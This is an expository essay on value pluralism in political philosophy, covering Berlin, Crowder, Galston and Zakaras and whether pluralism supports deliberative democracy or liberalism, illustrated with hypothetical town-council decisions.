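# Value pluralism and deliberative democracy: from many values to collective decisions

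## Plural values and two models of democracy

Value pluralism is the view, in moral and political philosophy, that basic human values are objective and many, that they sometimes conflict, and that some of them have no common measure. Liberty and equality are the usual example. More of one often means less of the other, and pluralists deny that any formula settles the right balance between them once and for all. A state still has to settle on one tax law and one school curriculum, so political theorists ask how a society should decide when its members care, often rightly, about different things. Some answer that pluralism favours democracy, because giving many people a say means that many values are represented. Others go further and recommend deliberative democracy, in which citizens or their representatives exchange reasons before they decide.

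Isaiah Berlin established pluralism in political theory with *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, the American philosopher Sterling Lamprecht had already proposed an ethical doctrine called pluralism in 1920 and 1921, in language strikingly close to Berlin's. Berlin never set out his view in full, so his followers have had to piece it together from his essays and lectures.

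### What pluralists claim

Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, a doctoral dissertation on Berlin's pluralism and its politics, finds four claims in those writings.

Values differ in kind, and no master value contains them all. This is a stronger claim than that many things are good. A utilitarian who thinks pleasure is the only ultimate good will agree that friendship and knowledge are good too, but will explain both by the pleasure they bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) calls the weaker claim non-foundational pluralism, and almost everyone accepts it. Berlin's followers hold that there is more than one ultimate value.

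Values can also conflict, and no arrangement of society will end these conflicts. Berlin had in mind conflicts that would remain even without the shortages of time and money that explain some others. In one of his examples, which comes from Machiavelli and which Bourke retells, a person can seek power and political glory or Christian humility and restraint, but not both. In the lecture, Berlin describes ordinary life as a choice between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute".

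Some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure and no ranking that holds in all cases. Bourke quotes Berlin's closing pages, which describe human goals as "many, not all of them commensurable, and in perpetual rivalry".

The fourth claim is that values are in some sense objective. Bourke takes this to mean that judgments about value can be correct or incorrect, and he leaves open what sort of thing a value is. This claim is the easiest of the four to separate from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value pluralism treats the view as independent of any theory about the nature of morality, so a philosopher could accept plurality, conflict and incommensurability without accepting objectivity. The political arguments seem to need objectivity, though. If values were only tastes, the only loss when a law left one out would be the disappointment of the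 people who had that taste.

The opposite view, monism, is that one value or one formula settles every conflict between values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Berlin, he understood monism as the belief that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together into a single whole. He thought this belief was dangerous as well as false, because anyone certain of a future final harmony can justify almost any sacrifice of freedom to reach it. This may accurately describe some tyrants, but it does not refute monism, because a monist can also believe that nobody knows the formula well enough to force it on other people.

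A better argument against monism starts from regret. Someone who has chosen rightly may still regret what she gave up, which would be odd if she had simply chosen more of the same thing over less. The philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams infer that she gave up a different value. Thomas Hurka, defending monism, replies with a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. Giving ten is better, but the first person then gets nothing, which is regrettable even if pleasure is the only value. The encyclopedia's entry on value pluralism accepts that there is regret here but doubts that it is moral regret, since on the monist's own measure choosing the larger total involves no moral loss. Monists can add that their theory is simpler and that it explains why the items on the pluralist's list are values at all. Bourke concedes that there is no deductive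 proof of incommensurability, but accepts it because it fits our experience of choice better than the alternatives do. That seems about the right degree of confidence, since pluralism is a plausible but contested premise for political argument.

Pluralists also have to distinguish their position from relativism, the view that moral judgments hold only relative to a culture or an outlook. Berlin compares the relativist to someone who takes his coffee white, sees that you take yours black, and thinks there is nothing to discuss. The comparison has a weakness, because a person can understand a taste for black coffee without having any reason to share it. Yumatle (2015), in *Pluralism*, offers a more useful distinction. Relativists treat each culture as the final authority on its own values, while pluralists locate the conflict among values themselves, within cultures as well as between them.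 Pluralists can therefore argue that a whole society has neglected something worth having. They also accept rational limits on what can count as a moral value, as Weinstock (1998) points out in *Moral pluralism*.

### Incompatible, incommensurable, incomparable

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for a jumble of loosely related ideas. One of her examples, in which a woman is offered a thrilling job in a city far from her friends, is enough to distinguish the main ones.

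Exciting work and daily life among her friends are *incompatible* for her, which means she cannot have both in full. On Chang's reading, Berlin sometimes meant only this by "incommensurable". But incompatibility alone does not make a choice hard. Two films that start at the same hour are incompatible, and choosing between them is easy if one is terrible.

The two goods are *incommensurable*, in Chang's sense, if no unit measures both. The woman cannot calculate that the job is worth three times as much as the friendships, or that she would lose twenty units of intimacy by moving. She may still be able to judge which choice is better. If the new job is only a little more interesting than her present one, and her friends are the centre of her life, she can say that staying is better, but not by how much.

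The options are *incomparable* if even that kind of judgment fails, so that neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds. Philosophers usually argue for incomparability with what Chang elsewhere named the small improvement argument. Suppose the woman finds neither option better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary should make the job the better option. Yet she might be just as undecided about the improved offer, in which case the options were never equal. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, made the same point with the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

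Philosophers dispute what the argument establishes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reviews the main replies. The woman may not know enough about the two lives. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, with borderline cases that have no definite answer, as John Broome argues. Chang thinks the options are comparable after all, by a fourth relation that she calls being "on a par". *Incommensurable Values* also uses the words differently from Chang, calling two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equal, so a reader has to check what each writer means.

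Most of the political argument does not depend on incomparability. Berlin denied that values have a common currency and that any value always comes before another, but there can still be good reasons for a choice in a particular case. The woman may be right to stay in a year when a friend is seriously ill and right to go two years later, but she has no general rule that puts friends before work or work before friends. Bourke reports that George Crowder, a political theorist who defends liberalism on pluralist grounds, understands incommensurability in much this way, as the impossibility of ranking values "in the abstract or in general". John Gray, another of Berlin's interpreters and a critic of liberalism, takes the more radical view that when incommensurable values conflict, reasons cannot settle the choice and people can only commit themselves. If Gray is right, public deliberation about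 such conflicts has little prospect of a reasoned result.

### Three things called pluralism

Suppose a town has to decide whether its shops must close on Sundays. One councillor, who has no religion, finds the decision difficult because she values a shared day of rest, the shopkeepers' freedom to trade, and equal treatment for people who rest on another day. Compulsory closing serves the first but sacrifices some of the other two. Bourke calls the theory that describes her position the "moral-practical" version of value pluralism. It concerns goods, the things people aim at when they choose, and it applies to one person thinking alone as much as to a council.

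The town also has Christians who keep Sunday, Jews who keep Saturday and many people who keep no sabbath. This is a plurality of groups with different cultures, ways of life and beliefs about how to live. Bourke calls this the "societal groupings" version and finds that Berlin moves back and forth between the two versions, partly because he drew on Vico and Herder, eighteenth-century writers who wrote about the variety of whole societies.

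Reasonable pluralism is the American philosopher John Rawls's term for the fact that reasonable people hold different religious, moral and philosophical doctrines. Bourke rightly thinks it very similar to the societal groupings version, although a way of life also includes many habits that nobody has made into a doctrine. Neither implies that values themselves are plural. For example, a town of monists, each devoted to a different highest good, would be a clear case of reasonable pluralism, even though every resident would think value pluralism false.

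Bourke accuses Berlin, Crowder, Gray and the American theorist William Galston of confusing the plurality of goods with the plurality of groups, and the mistake has political consequences. When groups live differently, the obvious questions are about toleration and how neutral the state should be, and liberals have a long tradition of answering them. Without religious differences, those questions mostly disappear, but the councillor still has to weigh rest against the freedom to trade. The confusion also leads to error in the other direction. Disagreement between two groups does not show that the losing side stood for something valuable, since that side may simply have been wrong. The claim that a decision sacrifices a real good therefore needs a premise about goods.

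Galston suggests that many values make for many legitimate ways of living, because every way of life is a selection and ordering of values from a much wider field. This is a plausible account of how cultures come to differ. Bourke objects that ways of life need not be incommensurable just because some of the goods in them are, though they may still be hard to compare.

### One town, three procedures

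Berlin separated the question of who governs from the question of how far their authority reaches, which people tend to blur when they talk about freedom. Aggregative and deliberative democrats differ on a third question, how those who govern come to a decision.

An *aggregative* democracy makes collective decisions by combining the preferences people already have, usually through voting. If the town holds a ballot and 55 per cent of voters favour closing, the shops close. Voters don't have to explain their choices, and a vote cast from deep conviction counts the same as one cast on a whim.

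In a *deliberative* democracy, citizens or their representatives exchange reasons before they decide, and the decision draws its authority from that exchange. Bourke describes the practice as collective reasoning about the choices people make together. At a public meeting, a Jewish shopkeeper might explain that he would lose two days' trade a week under the law, since he already closes on Saturday. A shop assistant might answer that without a common day off she hardly sees her children. Somebody might propose that each owner pick a closing day, and somebody else might object that this gives up the shared day, which was the point of the law. The town may well still vote, but by then the voters will have heard what would be lost under each option, and some may have changed what they want.

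*Liberal* democracy is majority rule through elections, limited by individual and minority rights. It concerns how far authority reaches, so it can be combined with either procedure. If the law passes, the shopkeeper can argue in court that it violates his freedom of religion, and if the judges agree, the size of the majority makes no difference. Berlin thought such limits indispensable because democracy is "logically uncommitted" to individual liberty and has sometimes failed to protect it while following its own principles. He took the point from Benjamin Constant, the French liberal who asked why a man should care whether a popular government or a monarch crushes him.

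Value pluralism may have no bearing on the choice among these models of democracy. Berlin used pluralism to argue for the freedom to choose, which is not an argument for majority rule, and Gray denies that pluralism gives liberal institutions any special standing. Bourke calls the underlying difficulty the priority problem. People who hold that no value comes first in every case seem to have no general reason to put democratic values, or liberty, first. Crowder nevertheless thinks that pluralists can be democrats on principle, and connects the range of voices in a democracy with the range of values that its decisions respect.

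Even if he is right, how much democracy pluralism calls for is still an open question. Votes and rights might be enough if ballots already bring people's values into the decision and courts protect those who lose. But a ballot records only which option a voter prefers, not what the voter thinks would be lost by choosing it or whom it would hurt. If a decision between conflicting values has to take account of those things, pluralists have a reason to want deliberation too.

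## The argument from many values to many voices

Crowder (2019), in *Value Pluralism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy*, argues that pluralists have good reason to be democrats. He is answering Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who accuses Berlin of neglecting constitutional and democratic institutions and of being hostile to them. Crowder concedes that Berlin never discussed democracy at length, but he denies the hostility and thinks that Berlin's pluralism strongly supports such institutions. His case for democracy runs from values to voices:

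1. There are many genuine values, and no general ranking puts them in order.
2. A society should therefore make room for a wide range of them.
3. Different people voice different values.
4. Democracy lets more voices into government than its rivals do.
5. So pluralism favours democracy.

Bernard Williams gives a reason for society to make room for many values in his introduction to *Concepts and Categories*, a collection of Berlin's philosophical essays. If there are many genuine and competing values, he reasons, then the closer a society comes to living by just one, the more of them it neglects or suppresses. He concludes that "more, to this extent, must mean better." Theorists call this the diversity argument. Crowder had long used it to defend liberalism, most directly in *Value Pluralism, Diversity and Liberalism* (2015). His article on democracy extends it from the goods that a society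 contains to the people who take part in governing it.

Crowder also draws on the British political theorist Richard Bellamy for the point that democracy exposes dominant groups to challenge. A ruling class of landowners may sincerely believe that a government need protect only property and order. As long as nobody else can vote, they never have to defend that belief to people who doubt it. Once tenants can vote, candidates have to tell them what the government will do about rents, and the landowners can lose. Bellamy's point brings political power into the argument, because rulers can't ignore a group that can remove them as easily as one that can only petition them.

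Berlin came close to Crowder's conclusion. In a 1988 interview with the philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo, he said that he believed in "a specifically pluralist democracy". He wanted a democracy that would consult, compromise and recognise the claims of groups and individuals, because he thought that a majority could be as single-minded as any monarch. Crowder attaches a similar condition, writing that pluralism supports democracy "as long as this is inclusive in its outcomes".

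### Does more mean better?

It is odd for pluralists to count values, because they say that values have no common measure, and a count treats each value as one unit. By that method, a society with wit, elegance and good manners ranks above one with liberty and justice, which is implausible. The total also depends on how we divide values up. Freedom of speech, worship and movement could be three values or three parts of one, so drawing finer distinctions could raise a society's score without any change in the society.

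Some comparisons avoid this difficulty. Suppose one society has at least as much liberty and security as another, and also has beautiful public buildings, which the other lacks. Other things being equal, the society with the buildings is better, and we can see this by comparing the two on each value separately, without working out how much security a fine town hall is worth. Economists call this relation dominance. It rarely holds when values conflict, though, and pluralists insist that they do. The money for the town hall could have paid for more police, so the society with the buildings will probably have a little less security than it could have had, and perhaps less than its neighbour. If it has less than its neighbour, neither society dominates the other, and anyone who still prefers the one with the buildings has to judge that they are worth the loss of security.

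Neal (2009), in *The Path Between Value Pluralism and Liberal Political Order*, treats Crowder's diversity argument as an example of a common "spatial" defence of liberalism. The spatial metaphor makes the argument look stronger than it is, because giving one value more room often leaves less for another. Crowder accepts that goods conflict, and says that value diversity therefore involves coordination as well as multiplicity. For example, a society that values both equality of opportunity and parents' freedom to help their children has to find an arrangement in which each has some effect. Proclaiming equality of opportunity while letting parents buy their children any advantage they like does not achieve this.

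This reply frees the norm from crude arithmetic but makes it less decisive. Two societies may coordinate the same values differently, one with high taxes and good public schools, the other with low taxes and more private choice. The advice to seek diversity does not tell us which is better. The norm still implies that leaving out a genuine value always counts against an arrangement, although other considerations may outweigh the omission. Williams's qualification, "to this extent", suggests that he claimed little more than this.

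Even a presumption this weak may support letting many people speak, because hearing the case for a value is much easier than realising it. A council can hear arguments for and against a road in one evening, but it cannot both build the road and leave the valley alone. The objection to counting is therefore much more serious for claims about what a government should do than for claims about whom it should hear.

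Robert Talisse, an American philosopher, thinks the argument fails from the start because pluralism only describes how values relate to one another, and no norm follows from that description. Crowder replies, following the philosopher John Kekes, that pluralism is also an evaluative theory, "motivated by concern for human beings actually living good lives". It would be clearer to call this concern an extra premise, because somebody could accept every pluralist claim about the structure of value and still not care whether other people's lives went well. The premise is easy to grant, since almost everyone agrees that good lives are worth promoting. There is a larger dispute about whether pluralism can favour any political order, even with such a premise.

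### Nine voices, two values

Suppose an elected council of nine has to decide whether a company may quarry a hill that some local people hold sacred. Seven members speak for growth, meaning jobs and tax revenue, and two speak for the site, so the council hears nine voices but only two values. If it expanded to ninety members in the same proportions, it would hear seventy speeches for growth and twenty for the site, but still only two values.

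One person can also hold several values, like the councillor who was torn over Sunday closing. If one of the seven has walked on the hill since childhood and has a brother who needs work, a candid speech from her would bring both values into the debate. The number of speakers is therefore a poor guide to the range of values a government hears.

In *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, Weinstock thinks it a mistake to suppose that social groups embody ways of life and that each way of life embodies its own values, or its own ranking of them. If he is right, we can't count groups on the assumption that the quarry workers and the hill's worshippers each have a value of their own. Weinstock could not, for example, make the life of a monk in a Shinto temple his own, but if its value lies in contemplation, he can presumably find contemplation in some other life. He also argues that the divisions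 that lead liberals to call for toleration come more from political differences than from differences about value. The two councillors might care about jobs as much as the other seven do, and object mainly because outsiders always decide what happens to their land.

Crowder can partly answer this criticism, because he distinguishes value pluralism from cultural pluralism and wants pluralists to put diversity of values ahead of diversity of cultures. He does not have to claim that giving another culture a seat on a council always makes the council's values more diverse. But his argument still needs some connection between people and values, because without one it gives no reason to include more people.

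A more modest connection is easier to defend. New participants more often show that a decision affects a familiar value in a way others had missed than introduce a value nobody had thought of. Suppose that nine able-bodied councillors, all of whom care about freedom of movement, approve a footbridge with steps at both ends. A wheelchair user who joins the council tells them that the bridge denies her the freedom they already value. People with different lives know different things about the harm a law does and who suffers it, even when they agree about what is valuable.

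The connection between voices and values is strongest where a government excludes a whole class of people. If women or tenants have no vote, officials are likely to overlook the values that matter most to those groups, and will not lose office for it. Adding seven tenants to a chamber of landowners might therefore increase value diversity far more than adding seven landowners would. The claim that democracy lets in more voices is better read as a claim that it does not exclude whole classes of people. Even then, inclusion only tends to bring in more values. An electorate of millions can overlook the same value, as electorates of every class once did with the treatment of animals.

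Voters also bring prejudices, which pluralists do not count as values. A councillor who favours the quarry because it would drive the worshippers out of the district has not contributed a value, but his vote still counts. A democrat can reply that somebody would have to administer any test for false values, and that people in power would be tempted to fail their opponents. That seems right as practical advice, but it means that an open franchise is a compromise between including genuine values and excluding false ones, since it does nothing to exclude them at the start.

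### Voters who believe in one value

Many voters are not pluralists. Some think that obedience to God comes before everything, others that only happiness ultimately counts. It is not obvious whether a pluralist should welcome their votes. Weinstock argues that pluralists must regard monists such as these as mistaken and, if they think it better for people to hold true beliefs, must want monists to change their minds, other things being equal. His example is the Amish, a Christian community in North America whose members try to keep their children from seeing other ways of life as real options. Theorists such as Galston appeal to pluralism to defend toleration of such groups, yet the groups themselves do not seem to believe in pluralism.

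Weinstock says that pluralists of Galston's kind cannot reply that the monists' errors may cancel out. According to that reply, a society in which some people live only for God, some only for art and some only for profit might realise a wide range of values even though nobody in it recognised more than one. Someone whose ethical theory is about producing the best outcomes can accept false beliefs that produce them. But pluralism, as Weinstock understands it, only describes the domain of value. We would need a separate theory to conclude that we should increase the number of values people realise, even if this involves error.

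Crowder, however, holds a theory of roughly that sort. He thinks a society ought to make room for many values, and he calls pluralism evaluative as well as descriptive. He can therefore welcome monists as people who unintentionally add to the range of values in public life. This defence depends on the claim that more values are better, and the problem of counting limits that claim. So the diversity argument has to justify both democracy itself and the monist's place in politics.

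Galston instead thinks that some genuine goods allow or even require illusion, so truth need not come first. Weinstock objects that this is an outside theorist's view of the Amish, who themselves care about truth as much as anyone does and would deny living by a useful mistake. He also notes that someone who lives like a monist may not be one. An Amish farmer might think that other lives are fully valuable but not right for people like him.

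Much of the difficulty disappears if we separate wanting people to vote from wanting them to keep their present opinions. A pluralist can try to persuade the believer that art has a value of its own and still defend her right to vote if she is never persuaded. Single-minded people are also often useful in debate. If both councillors who spoke for the hill think nothing matters as much, they will probably find every argument in its favour, as a barrister does for a client. Single-minded people become a problem when they have power, because a monist majority may see no loss in what it gives up. Seven councillors who believe that only growth has value will listen to the speeches about the hill and find nothing in them to weigh against it.

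### The ruler who balances values

If the goal is for government to respect many values, a sufficiently thoughtful autocrat might achieve it. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin observed that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom, and suggested that original thinkers and minorities may have suffered less persecution in Frederick the Great's Prussia than in many democracies.

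Suppose a ruler of this kind sets out to balance values. She reads petitions, tours the provinces and appoints a board of nine advisers, each to speak for a different value. The elected council's debate about the hill covered only two values, so her government hears a wider range and may act on more of them. A democrat who says that autocracy always neglects values has to deny that such a ruler is possible, and I see no argument in pluralism that rules her out.

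Her subjects, however, depend on her judgment about which values deserve an adviser. If she appoints nobody to speak for sacred places, the people who love the hill can petition her, but they cannot vote her out or stand for office. Bellamy's point about challenge matters more here than the diversity argument, because it explains why a democracy has some chance of correcting its omissions. It also applies to the ruler's successor, who may have no interest in balance and will inherit all her powers.

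A pluralist can add that taking part in one's own government is itself a value, and that the ruler's subjects lack it. Even perfect decisions would not make up for this loss. But because of the priority problem, pluralists cannot claim that it always outweighs other losses.

The comparison between democracy and autocracy is therefore partly empirical. It is reasonable to expect that rulers whom nobody can remove will eventually neglect people who cannot hurt them, but the evidence has to come from history and political science. In a later book, Crowder derives norms of value diversity, personal autonomy and inclusive democracy from the idea of value pluralism itself. Reflection on that idea may show why neglecting values is bad, but it cannot show which governments neglect them most.

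### Seven votes to two

After the debate about the hill, the council votes seven to two for the quarry. Speakers for both values had their share of the time, but one value prevailed completely. A pluralist would have no complaint if pluralism required only that government hear many values.

People can speak for a value at a meeting without the voters giving it any weight. The minutes would not show whether the seven gave the site any weight. That depends on how they would have voted if the quarry had promised three jobs instead of three hundred. If they would still have voted for it, the speeches about the hill meant nothing to them. If they would have spared the hill, they did give the site some weight, but judged that three hundred jobs mattered more.

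The two councillors needed five votes to save the hill, so they had to persuade three of the other seven. Because they failed, their presence made no difference to the result. The 7–2 score shows how many councillors preferred the quarry, not that growth is worth three and a half times as much as a sacred place. A council with different members might have voted to save the hill, even if the hill's worth had stayed the same.

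One such defeat may be defensible. But suppose the company applies to quarry nine more hills, and the same members make the same speeches and vote the same way each time. After ten votes the district has no sacred hills left, although the council heard the case for them at every meeting. The district has come close to the single-valued society that Williams warned against, through a procedure that excluded nobody. The inference from many voices to many values fails here because, according to the diversity argument, a society should make room for values in its life, and the council made room for this one only in its debates.

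Crowder's condition answers this problem. An inclusive democracy, in his sense, respects the voices and rights of minorities in its outcomes as well as in its votes. That cannot mean that the minority always wins. If two councillors could block every quarry, protecting the site would prevail as completely as growth did before, and the people who needed work would be the ones whose arguments never affected the decision. The council might instead confine the quarry to the far side of the hill, or open some hills and protect others, so that anyone reading ten years of its decisions could see that it cared about both values. Pluralists have no formula for how much protection is enough, so that remains a matter of judgment.

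The condition also means that pluralists have reason to support democracy only if its outcomes are inclusive, and the thoughtful autocrat's outcomes could be inclusive too. But democracy gives the losers a way to fight back. After ten defeats, the two councillors can publish the record, campaign on it and try to win three more seats at the next election. This power is valuable, but it does little for a minority too small or too unpopular ever to win those seats.

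Crowder doubts that pluralists can rely on today's democracies to be inclusive enough, partly because of the war on terror and the rise of populism. The research he cites includes studies of how Americans weighed civil liberties against security after terrorist attacks, and of the effect of radical-right populism on immigration policy in Austria and Italy. Because governments can restrict a minority's freedom with the approval of most voters, Crowder thinks pluralists would be unwise to give up judicial review.

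## Whether incommensurability can favour any political order

Judicial review removes certain liberties from majority control. Recommending it as a permanent arrangement, as Crowder does, implies that those liberties should usually prevail when they conflict with something the majority wants, such as safety or national unity. But pluralists deny that liberty ranks above safety or unity in general, which raises the question of what reason they can have for putting liberty, autonomy or political participation first.

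Bourke sets out this priority problem roughly as follows. Every political order that aims at more than power alone gives some goods general priority over others, whether individual freedom, the production of wealth or the salvation of souls. To justify the order, a theorist has to give general reasons for that ranking. But if basic values are incommensurable, the reasons for preferring one to another depend on the particular situation and do not support a general ranking. Value pluralism therefore cannot justify a political order.

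The woman choosing between a job and her friends could decide without a general ranking, by looking at her circumstances that year, but a constitution has to guide judges in cases nobody has yet imagined.

The difficulty comes from incommensurability rather than plurality. Someone who believed in ten basic values but ranked them in a strict order would know which to put first. Bourke thinks the problem is most serious for liberals, because they give rights nearly absolute force. But it is just as serious for a pluralist who wants a religious state, since he has no general reason to put holiness before liberty.

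Critics make two charges against pluralists who defend liberalism. One is that these pluralists contradict themselves by ranking a value after denying that values have a general ranking. Boutland (2017), who hopes to rescue the pluralist case for liberalism, attributes this charge to Gray, Talisse and the political theorist Matthew Moore. The milder charge is that liberalism doesn't follow from pluralism, which could be true even if the two are consistent.

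### Crowder's early doubts

Crowder began as one of the critics. In a 1994 article he examined six values that might connect pluralism to liberalism: tolerance, freedom of choice, humanity, diversity, personal autonomy, and truthfulness. Each argument had two steps, that pluralism supports the value and that the value supports liberalism. Crowder rejected the first step for five of the values and the second for truthfulness. He often repeated that, for a pluralist, each was only one value among others, so it was "always open to the pluralist to ask, why not the illiberal option?"

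Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, replied that Crowder had mistaken the pluralist view that no value wins every conflict with another for the view that reason cannot help us decide which should win in a particular case. In their example, a woman's loyalty to her brother conflicts with justice. If he has emptied a pension fund, she should probably report him, but if he has kept quiet about a few pounds of taxable income, she may reasonably protect him. She can discuss both cases with other people, and they may agree. Berlin and Williams see no reason to think, as Crowder had suggested, that she must fall back on her own preferences. They also see no reason why a judgment about one case should be less rational than a rule that justice always comes first, since people who disagree about cases are at least as likely to disagree about the rule.

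They also remark that some conflicts, particularly in public policy, are better settled by simple, published rules than by individual judgment. This largely answers the charge of contradiction. A legislature might forbid the police to open private letters without a warrant, because officers who decided case by case would open too many. The rule puts privacy ahead of detection in thousands of cases, but legislators can vote for it because of how officers behave, without believing that privacy is the higher value.

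Berlin and Williams add that a pluralist only has to make a better case for the liberal's favoured value than the liberal's enemies can make for theirs. This does not require a universal ranking of values, although they admit that pluralism may be a problem for liberals who claim that a value such as autonomy has overriding importance. They do not make the better case themselves. They doubt that it will be found in abstract argument, and expect to learn more about liberalism's strengths from society and history.

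So their reply answers the charge of contradiction but not the milder charge. Berlin seems to have accepted this. He told Jahanbegloo that he believed in both liberalism and pluralism but that "they are not logically connected". *Um pluralismo liberal* (Zakaras 2018), the Portuguese translation of a 2013 essay, quotes a remark from 1997, the year Berlin died, that pluralism allows all kinds of illiberalism. Crowder moved in the opposite direction. His 1996 response to Berlin and Williams shows him beginning to change his mind, and by 2002 he was defending liberalism on pluralist grounds.

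### From having to choose to being free to choose

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin suggested a more direct connection. Because human ends collide, people must choose between them, and he thought this was why they value the freedom to choose so highly. Crowder and others object that Berlin derives an "ought" from an "is". Talisse makes a similar objection to the diversity argument.

Bourke thinks this objection dismisses Berlin too quickly, and offers a more charitable version of the argument. A government that makes people's choices for them has to persuade them that it chose well, and its account will probably leave out what they lost. People who choose for themselves are more likely to see that there was a real conflict and that they had to give up something valuable. Freedom of choice is therefore good partly because it lets people recognise the truth about their situation. But Bourke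 also points out that such choices can be agonising and that many people would rather not face them. He concludes that freedom of choice is valuable but too mixed a blessing to justify giving it political priority.

The argument would have a gap even without the agony. If no formula settles a conflict, somebody has to choose, but it does not follow that the choice should belong to the person whose life is at stake. Parents who arrange a daughter's marriage may weigh affection against security as carefully as she would. To show that the choice is hers, we need a premise about people's authority over their own lives. That premise is attractive, but someone could accept everything pluralists claim about values and still reject it. Any attempt to derive a right to personal autonomy from pluralism alone may have the same gap.

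### The illiberal pluralist

Gray used pluralism to challenge liberalism's claim to universal authority. As Zakaras explains, pluralists must reject any regime that defends itself by appeal to the one true ordering of values. This rules out many Marxist and Christian regimes, as well as liberal ones that justify themselves by appeal to Kant or utilitarianism. But it does not rule out some authoritarian governments, because their rulers need not claim that everyone else should live as their subjects do. Gray's examples include regimes sustained by Hinduism or Shinto, and others that aim only to preserve a local way of life.

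*Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism (And Two Cheers for Classical Liberalism)* (Baltzly 2014) describes "the John Gray worry" that if human values are diverse, diverse forms of government can embody them equally well, so liberalism is at most one of several equally valid systems. This inference is too quick, because there may be many good forms of government without every government being good. A government can be bad at serving almost any value, and pluralists can criticise it for that. But Gray's argument requires only one illiberal government that serves genuine values well.

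Zakaras describes how such a government might defend itself. Its legislators admit that the way of life they enforce is only one of many valuable ones. They argue that people in tolerant societies face strong temptations, and that many, perhaps most, end up living for possessions and pleasure, which the legislators consider worthless. Enforcing a single good way of life shuts out other good ones, but also most of the bad ones, so they claim that a larger share of their citizens live well. Zakaras finds similar reasoning in the British judge Patrick Devlin, who argued in the 1950s that homosexuality should be a crime because it threatened the moral fabric of British life. On Zakaras's reading, Devlin thought that without ideals upheld by law and culture, people tend to sink into degradation.

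Most readers will find this repellent, and liberals have the obvious answer that officials cannot be trusted to tell degraded lives from valuable ones, as Devlin's own example illustrates. Zakaras agrees that the objection is powerful but says it has little to do with value pluralism. He is asking whether the legislators contradict their own pluralism, and they don't appear to.

In one of several replies in his later work, Crowder tries to draw a norm from the concept of pluralism itself. He argues that if many values are objective, recognising them means endorsing them all on an equal footing, and from there he moves to the diversity argument. Neal objects that calling values equal means measuring them, which pluralists say we cannot do. Crowder could answer that he means only that no value has a lower standing in advance, which needs no measurement. But that weakens the norm, because Zakaras's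 legislators can admit that the values they exclude have full standing and still judge that excluding them does more good than harm. Zakaras also asks why the number of values in a society should matter if they survive only in small enclaves that most people ignore. He thinks Moore (2009) had already made an effective case against this step in *Pluralism, Relativism, and Liberalism*, which disputes three arguments for pluralism's political consequences. According to Moore, those arguments try to show that pluralism makes either liberalism or a limited form of peaceful coexistence morally preferable.

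Crowder allows a society to limit the number of goods it contains, because too many goods can make a coherent life impossible. Illiberal legislators can defend their restrictions on the same ground. Crowder also takes from Kekes the view that a good life needs variety, including beauty and play as well as discipline, but, as Zakaras says, few illiberal societies are narrow enough to exclude these. Crowder's remaining argument is that pluralism makes reasonable disagreement likely, and that governments can seldom suppress it by force without great harm. This is a good reason for toleration in a divided country, but a much weaker one where nearly everyone already lives the same way.

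Crowder's *Justification and Psychology in Liberal Pluralism* (2013), published in *The Review of Politics* like the original essay, stressed how much he and Zakaras agree on, including pluralism itself and a broadly liberal politics. In his rejoinder, *Reply to Galston and Crowder* (2013), Zakaras explains that he meant the example to show only that there is "nothing incoherent" in a pluralist defence of illiberal institutions. He also denies that this leaves liberals with little to say. He thinks that Berlin, especially in an essay on John Stuart Mill, saw the connection between pluralism and liberalism as mainly psychological, because people who accept pluralism are more likely to have the empathy, imagination and openness that lead to tolerance. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how people behave and needs that kind of evidence, since understanding exactly what he is destroying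 may also make an official better at destroying it.

### Galston and the burden of proof

In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) and later works, William Galston bases his liberalism on protecting diversity. In a 2004 reply to Talisse, he denied that pluralism entails liberalism. He allowed that a state may enforce a way of life that its people completely agree on, and that repression may be acceptable when the only alternative is violence that would destroy basic decency. Otherwise, he thinks, pluralism requires something close to the freedom liberals defend.

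He argues that no single ordering of values is rationally required, so nobody can give all citizens a valid reason to live by a particular one, and forcing them to is unreasonable. In the exchange with Talisse, he imagined a legislator who wants to impose way of life T, arguing that it is better for everyone than U, V or W. Citizens can reply that they endorse U, V or W. If pluralism is true, the legislator will struggle to show that they are mistaken.

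The example works well against this legislator because he claims that T is better than U, V and W. Zakaras's legislators would instead say that T is good and that, without the law, too many people would choose something worthless. Against them, Galston needs the further principle that people may live by any defensible set of values unless the state has a very strong reason to stop them. He calls this principle expressive liberty, and in *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism* he describes it as an extension of the free exercise of religion to non-religious views of life. Zakaras objects that the argument depends entirely on this extra premise, which an illiberal pluralist can simply refuse.

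Galston had worried about how to limit pluralism's presumption in favour of liberty so that a political community could still function. In *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson (2009) argues that there is no such presumption to limit. If Galston is instead asking whether public order would survive once most people believed that pluralism entitled them to live as they liked, Arneson says that is a question of fact, which philosophical argument cannot answer.

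Arneson seems right that incommensurability alone does not determine who bears the burden of proof. If liberty and piety have no general ranking, a pluralist has no more reason to start with a presumption for liberty than with one for piety. But this doesn't rule out adopting a presumption for other reasons, and Bourke is too strict when he argues that presumptions are no easier to reconcile with incommensurability than priorities are. His reason is that the two work in much the same way in practice. American courts, for instance, allow the government to restrict even First Amendment freedoms when the public interest is pressing enough.

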